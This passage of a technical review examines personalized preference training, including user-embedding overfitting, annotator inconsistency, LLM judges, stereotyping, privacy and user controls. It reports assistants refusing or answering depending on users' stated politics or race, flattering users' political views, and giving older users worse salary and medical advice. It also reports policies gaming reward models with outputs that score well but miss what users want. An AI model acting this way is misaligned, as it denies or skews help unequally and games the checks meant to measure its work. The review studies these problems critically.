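where m_j(0) is the margin before the change and g_j is a gradient with 40,960 entries. Five such equations in 40,960 unknowns have a solution for any five target margins, unless the gradients happen to be linearly dependent. Training can therefore fit someone who clicked at random as easily as someone with firm tastes. The parameter count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because plain gradient descent from zero moves o only along combinations of the five gradients. Whether those directions help with the user's next choice depends on how closely the new pair resembles the old ones.

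### What sharing does to the ratio

The table applies several embedding designs to PRISM. Li and colleagues tested the single-token version only on Reddit summaries.

| Design | Numbers per user | Per conversation | Numbers in whole table | Per training comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens per user | 40,960 | 7,670 | 61.5 million | 9,560 |
| One token per user | 4,096 | 767 | 6.1 million | 956 |
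| 100 shared sets of vectors | 100 | 19 | 4.2 million | 660 |
| 10 shared sets of vectors | 10 | 2 | 425,000 | 66 |

Clusters reduce overfitting the most, because everyone's comparisons train the shared vectors and each user needs only a few weights. Ten weights can still fit five comparisons exactly, but they generally can't fit 22.

Writing each embedding as a shared part plus a personal offset, e_0 + o_i, gives users with little data a better starting point, though it does not reduce the parameter count. If the offset starts near zero and trains briefly, the embedding stays close to the common taste. When Li and colleagues removed e_0 in their Reddit experiment, accuracy on the training workers fell from 91.0% to 88.9%. Those workers had each supplied about 2,300 comparisons, more than 400 times the average number of conversations per PRISM participant, so the effect could be larger with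 sparse data.

The generic loss term adds no parameters either. It trains e_0 on all 6,431 comparisons, so e_0 has about six numbers per comparison. But the generic margin does not contain the offset o_i, so this term has no gradient with respect to o_i and can't stop it from overfitting. The term constrains only what users share, including the language model and, in the cluster-based version, the shared vectors.

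*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on similar users when scoring responses. Its reward model uses a user's past choices to write a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria. It averages the scores from several attempts at this, then adds the average score based on the histories of similar users. The method improved on earlier results by an average of 2.31% on personalized reward benchmarks, and pooling scores this way added about 3% more. The published formula gives the two averages equal weight however many choices the user has made, although someone with hundreds of comparisons should need less help from similar users than someone with five.

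### How often people repeat their own choices

Even unlimited data would not make a person's choices fully predictable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" seems to count as a failure to repeat the choice.

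People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If someone picks the first of two responses with probability p each time, independently, two of their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If people favor one response equally strongly in every pair, a match rate of 68% means they pick it 80% of the time, so accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

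The limit is lower if some pairs are easier than others. A person who always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest also has a match rate of 68%, but the best possible accuracy for that person is only 68%. The limit for these participants is therefore between 68% and 80%, or between 74% and 85% for their strong preferences.

Inconsistency also makes ordinary users look like minority users. Suppose 5% of users have tastes opposite to the majority's, and everyone picks the response they like better 80% of the time. With five comparisons each, 94% of the minority go against the majority taste in most of their comparisons, but so do 6% of the other users. Because the other users outnumber the minority 19 to 1, they make up 54% of the people who appear to belong to it. With 21 comparisons each, the other users' share falls to about 2%.

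Repeated judgments can separate differences in taste from noise. If everyone has the same taste, people repeat their own choices no more often than they match other people's, however noisy those choices are. In the earlier 70/30 example, people would repeat their own choice 79% of the time, while two random people would agree only 55% of the time. This comparison requires a dataset in which people judge some pairs twice and different people judge the same pairs.

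*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make these checks before they personalize anything. Some annotators have no opinion but answer anyway, and others construct one on the spot from whatever stands out. In an analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more of the same data would not average it out. However, removing inconsistent annotators risks also removing a viewpoint they share.

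Consistent choices do not necessarily reflect taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, but to a different question from the one other annotators are answering. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will also pass a repeat test unless the second session swaps the order. A user embedding could learn either habit as if it were a preference.

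### Margins without a limit

The DPO loss adds to the risk of overfitting. The loss on one comparison, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows, so if nothing else in the data contradicts a choice, no finite margin is optimal. In pooled training, annotators who disagree about similar responses keep the margins finite. A personal embedding removes much of this limit, and the user's own inconsistency may not restore it, since each pair usually appears only once. A flexible embedding can fit every choice, including mistakes, and then widen all the margins together. Choices without exceptions can have extreme results, as when P-DPO produced empty summaries for workers who always chose the shorter text.

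The policy can change quickly even when a wide margin is growing slowly. With a constant learning rate and gradients of roughly constant size, doubling the training time adds about 0.69 to a margin that is already wide. Since the margin is β times the change in log-odds between the two responses, the same doubling multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2^(1/β). The factor is 4 when β is 0.5 and 1,024 when β is 0.1.

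One remedy is therefore to raise β, which slows the drift but does not stop it. To predict a choice with 95% probability, the policy has to change the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 360 at β = 0.5, compared with about 6 trillion at β = 0.1. A larger β also weakens the policy's response to real tastes. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in the Reddit experiment that produced the empty summaries, and 0.1 on PRISM, where they had far less data per user.

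The IPO loss sets a finite target. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. IPO minimizes

(h − 1/(2β))².

If a user picks a response with probability p, the best value of h is (2p − 1)/(2β) under IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO. The table shows both for β = 0.1.

| Probability of the choice | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
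|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | No limit | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues give a personalized IPO loss in an appendix, but the printed formula divides one log-probability by another instead of taking the log of the probability ratio. They test only the DPO version. In Singh and colleagues' Roleplay test, FSPO did slightly better with the IPO loss than with the DPO loss. IPO still trains on mistaken choices, but its finite target limits how far each one can move the policy.

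A penalty on the size of the personal offset, which P-DPO's loss lacks, would have less effect as a user provides more comparisons. Suppose a user has always chosen the shorter response, the margin m is the same for every pair, and training adds a penalty of m²/2 to the DPO loss summed over the user's comparisons. The fitted probability that the user picks the shorter response is then 60% after one comparison, 76% after five and 90% after 22. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences, and it also recommends regularization. It suggests filtering the results with a shared safety model, which might limit the safety losses described earlier.

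Early stopping helps because rankings usually settle before margins do. In the Reddit experiment, P-DPO's accuracy leveled off before the end of the first pass through the data, but training continued for a second. Developers can find the stopping point with held-out comparisons from each user, though people with five conversations have little data to spare. One held-out choice from each of 1,500 users would measure average accuracy with a standard error of just over one percentage point. This is precise enough to choose β or a common stopping time, but not to tell whether a particular user's embedding helps. Even 100 held-out choices from one person would leave a standard error of about 4.6 points. Developers can instead group users by how much data they supplied and use the generic embedding for any group whose personal embeddings don't improve held-out accuracy.

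### Personalized against pooled reward models

Rezk and colleagues compared personalized and pooled reward models on three datasets with very different amounts of data per user. They trained the personalized models on one set of users, adapted them to new users, and tested them on the new users' held-out choices. The PRISM figures below are for the full test set.

| Dataset | Comparisons per training user | Comparisons per new user | Best personalized model | Pooled model |
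|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 2,097 | 100 | 87.0% | 73.7% |
| Pref-LaMP | 49 | 49 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| PRISM | 22 | 14.5 | 62.7% | 64.5% |

Personalization helped only on the Reddit data, where users differed in one simple matter of style and each training user supplied about 2,100 comparisons. Even there, two of the six personalized methods did worse than the pooled model. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the datasets also differ in how much people disagree, so the amount of data per user may not be the only cause.

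Kang, who proposed the user-diversity condition, cites these results and calls the evidence for personalization mixed. Rezk and colleagues attribute the conflict with more favorable papers partly to released code that does not reproduce the published results. They also point to missing pooled baselines and to datasets that do not allow direct comparison.

Some earlier evaluations of reward-guided writing used the same reward model to guide the text and to score it. Rezk and colleagues repeated this circular test with paper titles written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model from GenARM, a pooled method, scored guided titles above unguided ones 99.8% of the time, but the guided titles were slightly less similar to the ones users had given their own papers (a ROUGE-1 score of 45.2 against 45.5). With LoRE-Alt, a personalized method, the guided titles scored higher 96% of the time,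 but their average ROUGE-1 score was only 41.1 and varied widely between training runs. The policies had learned to write titles that the reward model scored highly but that were not what the user would have written.

These results apply less directly to DPO. Guiding generation requires a reward model to score unfinished text one token at a time, which introduces errors unrelated to personalization. The study's one P-DPO policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 40.7, compared with 41.4 for the same base model guided by a pooled reward. The study included no pooled DPO policy, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the user embeddings.

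### Can a benchmark predict writing quality?

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on 2,830 questions from different users. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a rubric of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred response that followed the rubric and a rejected response that avoided it. Human annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. On the rubric, the preferred responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Scores for general quality were closer, at 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred responses and 4.3 to 4.7 for the rejected ones.

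The best reward model chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, with no information about the user. Some of that accuracy must come from qualities most people want, including the small difference in general quality. With the rubric in its prompt, the same model scored 98% to 99%, so it could reliably apply a user's requirements when given them.

Inferring those requirements from past questions was much harder. The researchers fine-tuned five kinds of reward model and tested each with and without the user's profile in three subject areas. The profile improved 12 of the 15 results for the 8-billion-parameter versions but only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion-parameter versions.

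The researchers then used six general reward models to improve a small language model's answers, either by picking the best of 16 responses or by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the answers against each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking the best response and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

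*Personalized RewardBench* describes its accuracy scores as a faithful predictor of writing quality, but with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best answers with both methods. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and some policies became far worse than the untrained model. One policy's score on questions about society and culture fell from 0.138 to 0.009. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy might prevent some of these failures.

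### Language models as judges of personalization

Language model judges agree well with people about whether a response follows a description of a user. The judge in *Personalized RewardBench* favored the same response as human raters in 97.5% of pairs, but high agreement was expected because one response in each pair was written to ignore the rubric. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read user profiles and chose the more personalized and useful response, and the judge matched their majority choice 90% of the time. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), four researchers checked whether 200 responses followed a stated preference. Agreement between their majority verdicts and that study's judge was slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.85 compared with 0.80 in the graduate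 student study (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

None of these human raters was the user for whom the responses were written. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people about responses written for them. In each pair, the same model answered once with access to personal information and once without it. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalized response 38.7% of the time and the unpersonalized one 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected questions for which personal information changed the answer substantially, so these rates don't describe everyday requests.

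A language-model judge given the same personal information matched only 59.6% of participants' strong preferences, little better than always guessing the more common choice. The repeat test implies a limit of at least 74%, so the participants' inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement. The judge also chose the personalized response considerably more often than the participants did. This bias would inflate the win rate of any method whose responses visibly use information about the user. It may have affected the win rates for P-DPO and FSPO, which came from judges given the user's profile.

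Real users' choices can make automatic judgments more accurate. The same researchers had a language model compare the two responses on about a dozen features, such as whether they made unwarranted personal assumptions, and used participants' choices to learn how much each feature should count. Using only 291 clear preferences, they raised accuracy to 72.8% on people whose choices were not in the training data.

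## Stereotyping from user attributes

A developer who has only a few preference choices from a user can personalize the policy using attributes such as age, gender, nationality or politics. This avoids fitting thousands of parameters to a few conversations, but the policy then treats the user as a typical member of a group.

### What a policy can learn from a group label

If the added information c in a conditional policy π(y|x, c) is only a group label, two members of a group who enter the same prompt give the model identical input, so they get the same distribution of responses. Within each group, this is the same as pooled DPO, so for a single pair of responses the policy learns only how often the group as a whole prefers one to the other.

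Training can turn a modest difference in preferences between groups into an almost complete separation in the answers they receive. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of people in group A prefer bulleted answers to plain ones, compared with 40% in group B. Everyone picks the style they prefer 80% of the time, so group A picks bullets in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that uses both styles equally often, the trained policy would write bullets 92% of the time for group A and 8% of the time for group B.

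The table shows how often simpler rules would give people the wrong style.

| What the system knows | Rule | Wrong style |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One style for everyone | 50% |
| Group | The group's majority style | 40% |
| Group | Random, in the group's proportions | 48% |
| One past choice | The style the user chose | 20% |
| Three past choices | The style the user chose most often | 10% |

Using the group label to choose the majority style helps a little, but 40% of each group still gets a style they don't want. Varying the style in proportion to the group's preferences does worse, because it doesn't match bulleted answers to the users who want them. Observing one choice by the user halves the error, and adding the group label doesn't reduce it further. A member of group A who picks a plain answer once has a 73% chance of preferring plain answers, so the system should follow that choice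 rather than the label.

### How well attributes predict individual judgments

In this example, group membership explains 4% of the variance in who prefers bullets, which is typical of how well attributes predict people's judgments of text. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analyzed ten sets of ratings for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Information about the raters, mostly demographics but sometimes attitudes and habits, explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance.

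The same kind of information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. With two equal groups, that would correspond to about 92% of one group and 8% of the other voting for the same candidate. Attributes can therefore predict someone's vote well even if they poorly predict what that person finds rude. The election data included attitudes and behavior, so demographics alone would probably explain less.

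Hu and Collier also added the information about raters to the prompts of six large language models. The predictions improved modestly on average, but for GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, the share of variance explained fell on three of the four datasets.

Attributes might still add something to a person's own past judgments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a toxicity classifier that had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators, who had each supplied about 22 ratings. Adding layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation produced no significant improvement, and neither did adding layers shared by randomly chosen people. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average behavior describes each of its members.

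A larger test suggests that attributes sometimes seem to help because they let a model recognize individual annotators. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict individual ratings on five tasks, using data from 2,614 annotators. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding a unique annotator ID improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, attributes made almost no difference.

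The gains from attributes came mainly from people whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test data and therefore worked as an identifier. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. A policy trained on user profiles could likewise appear to have learned what groups want when it has memorized individuals.

However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attributes worked better than identifiers. All these models predicted ratings of existing text rather than writing responses. There is little evidence from DPO itself. P-DPO won more comparisons on PRISM with text about users than without it, but that text included the users' stated preferences as well as their demographics.

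### Models that speak for a group

When a language model simulates the users, as in FSPO's largest test, its choices may reflect stereotypes about groups, and a policy trained on those choices can learn the stereotypes.

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people. They prompted each model to speak as a member of one of 16 groups and asked open-ended questions, such as what life is like for that group in America. Some of the people answered for their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

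On the question about life in America, the models' answers were often more like the imitators' than the members', in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely records who wrote it, and text that names a group often comes from outsiders. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

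The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three points on a five-point scale of opinion. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name typical of the group often brought answers closer to those of group members, but did not remove the gap.

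These results are about prompting, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text linked to its author's identity. A DPO dataset of real users' choices would avoid portraying a group as outsiders see it, but conditioning on the group would still hide differences among its members.

### Answers that change with the user's identity

Other studies gave ordinary chat models information about the user and checked whether the answers changed. Many chat models have had some preference training, but none of these studies tested a policy trained on comparisons labeled by user. They therefore show what a base model may do before anyone personalizes it.

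A user's stated politics has the clearest effect on a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,700 invented user biographies followed by questions from national election surveys. In the eight models with enough usable answers, describing the user as liberal rather than conservative moved the answers 0.61 to 1.48 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects.

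Such a shift can happen even when the user doesn't state a political identity. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers matched political views that it could only infer from the persona. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measures the effects of the user's identity and opinion separately. In role-play tests, identity explained 4% to 15% of the variance in the model's political stance, and opinion explained 4% to 7%.

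Identity can also determine whether the user gets an answer at all. Such different treatment is common, but which users it favors depends on the system. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which the user revealed a view through small talk and then pressed for an opinion. On abortion, GPT-5.5 agreed with every kind of user and Gemma refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones.

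Refusals can vary with race too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examines 706 prompts that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 sometimes refused and sometimes answered. On these prompts, refusal rates differed significantly between stated racial identities, and refusals were much rarer when only the user's dialect signaled an identity. Selecting prompts this way exaggerates how often the model refuses in general, but the wording of the request doesn't explain the difference between stated identities.

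*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended lower salaries to older users for the same role and qualifications, and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor for the same symptoms. Both models also gave women more liberal answers to factual questions than they gave men.

Some adaptation to the user is reasonable. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained border documents to children by comparing them to a library card. A simpler explanation of the same facts suits a child. But an older person needs a doctor at least as much as a younger person with the same symptoms.

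### Representations without demographic labels

Methods that use user embeddings or past choices don't require a user's race, gender or religion, but the choices can still carry that information. P-DPO can work from an identifier alone, and EM-DPO needs only a record of which choices came from the same person.

An attribute that barely predicts any single preference may be easy to infer from many preferences together. Suppose that on each of many independent questions of style, 60% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the same option. Guessing a person's group from one preference is correct 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 preferences is correct 85% of the time, and one over 101 preferences about 98%. Real preferences are correlated, so reaching the same accuracy would take more of them, but a P-DPO embedding has ample capacity to encode them.

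Language models form internal representations of user attributes, such as race, from stereotypical cues. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three open models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, and used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read user attributes from the models' internal states. When the user never mentioned race but talked about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

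When a user asked directly about their own race, gender, age or social class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about the user's own culture after the conversations about Asian interests, Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a model what it has assumed about the user may therefore not reveal an assumption that affects its writing.

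This evidence is about ordinary chat models and does not establish that P-DPO's embeddings contain the same attributes. Researchers could check by training a probe on the embeddings of PRISM participants, who described themselves when they joined the study. No one seems to have published such a test.

### Stereotypes with no name

A latent type can work like a stereotype even if it matches no demographic group. Suppose nearly all members of one EM-DPO type want short answers, and 70% prefer religious advice about grief. A new user who picks a few short answers gets that type's policy. If the user later asks about grief, the policy will probably offer religious advice, which this user never requested and 30% of the type's members do not want.

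Inferring preferences from a learned user type is like inferring them from a demographic group, but it is harder to detect. A developer can compare answers for women and men, but "type 3" has no obvious meaning, and the user has no name for what the system has assumed. Borrowing data from similar users protects against overfitting but creates this risk of stereotyping. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) warns that a system may borrow in this way when it has little data about someone, and classifies the resulting assumptions as profiling.

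A hidden type can also correspond to a demographic group. For example, if EM-DPO fully recovered the four countries in its polling experiment, the developer would have a policy for each nationality without having used country labels.

P-DPO's blended embeddings allow finer distinctions, but in the cluster-based version, tastes that usually occur together in the training data may still be hard to separate for an unusual user.

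### Agreement with the user's views

More accurate personalization can cause a different problem. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that personalized models may narrow what people read and confirm what they already believe, which could together lead to political polarization. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) raises the same concern about echo chambers. Neither paper measures these effects on users.

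The DPO loss can produce this kind of stereotyping when the policy is conditioned on the user. Suppose half of all users are on the left and half on the right, and each picks the answer that agrees with their views 80% of the time. If the prompts don't reveal those views, DPO on the pooled data favors neither side. A policy conditioned on the user's side instead fits an implicit reward margin of 1.39 in favor of that side. If the reference policy is evenly balanced, the trained policy agrees with the user 94% of the time at β = 0.5 and practically always at β = 0.1.

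Even a pooled policy can learn to agree with opinions in the prompt. Conditioning on the user extends this agreement to prompts that reveal no opinions. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok adjusted its answers on gun control after users had discussed only abortion.

### Privacy

All of this requires personal data. In the 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues point out that personalized systems may gather intimate details, which makes a security breach more harmful and may conflict with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation. They expect profiling to be more likely when a system infers traits without telling users than when users state their preferences.

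Removing names from a dataset doesn't make its users anonymous. Orlikowski and colleagues found that four ordinary attributes could single people out, and a long record of choices is even more distinctive. Deleting a user's data is also difficult. A developer can erase the user's row from P-DPO's embedding table, but the user's comparisons still influence the generic embedding and the language model, which were trained on them.

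### Letting users correct the system

One safeguard is to let users say who they are and have that override the system's guesses, but stating an identity in the conversation is not always enough. When users of Gemma 2 stated one identity and then discussed interests stereotypical of another, the probe often predicted the stereotyped one. For non-binary and White users, for example, it predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%.

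Neplenbroek and colleagues had more success by adding the probe's direction for the stated group to the model's activations while it was running. The stated group was then the model's top prediction in more than 77% of conversations. For many groups, this was true in every conversation. Too strong an adjustment made the model repeat the group's name instead of answering.

The same technique mostly failed when used to make the models assume nothing about the user. Steering toward "no information" made them mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. A user would therefore have to disclose personal information to replace a wrong assumption, and could not simply remove it.

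Personalized DPO policies that use embeddings would need their own version of this control, such as a simple switch that replaces the personal embedding with the generic one.

### Giving priority to the user's own choices

Data from an individual user should outweigh group data as soon as any is available. Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes added nothing once the model could identify the annotator, which supports this priority. Attributes also barely helped with new annotators, which weakens the case for using them as a temporary guess. Asking a new user to make one or two informative choices may be more accurate and less intrusive than asking for their age and race.

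This evidence comes from predicting ratings, so a DPO policy that receives both a user's profile and their choices may not weigh them correctly. Developers could test this by giving the policy a user whose choices contradict the stated profile and checking which it follows. They could also swap the profile while keeping the choices fixed. The swap should change the output less as the user supplies more choices.

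### Limiting what may vary

Some parts of an answer should perhaps be the same for everyone. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues proposed three levels of control. Law would rule out content such as incitement to genocide, the model's provider would set further limits, and users could adjust whatever remained, such as reading level and style. In an earlier paper, they suggested that a provider could require several viewpoints on contentious subjects to counter the pull toward agreement. The researchers tested neither policy proposal.

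Timoneda's experiment provides some evidence that personalization can be limited by topic. All six systems adapted to the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, but five gave firm answers about climate change and Nazism regardless of who asked. Abortion was harder because no answer was acceptable to everyone and the developers had chosen very different rules.

A developer using P-DPO could enforce such a limit by switching to the generic embedding whenever a prompt concerns a protected topic. This would require recognizing the topic reliably, and users could still reveal their views in the prompt. Medical advice needs a finer rule, since a patient's age may be a valid reason to change the recommendation but the patient's politics should not affect it.
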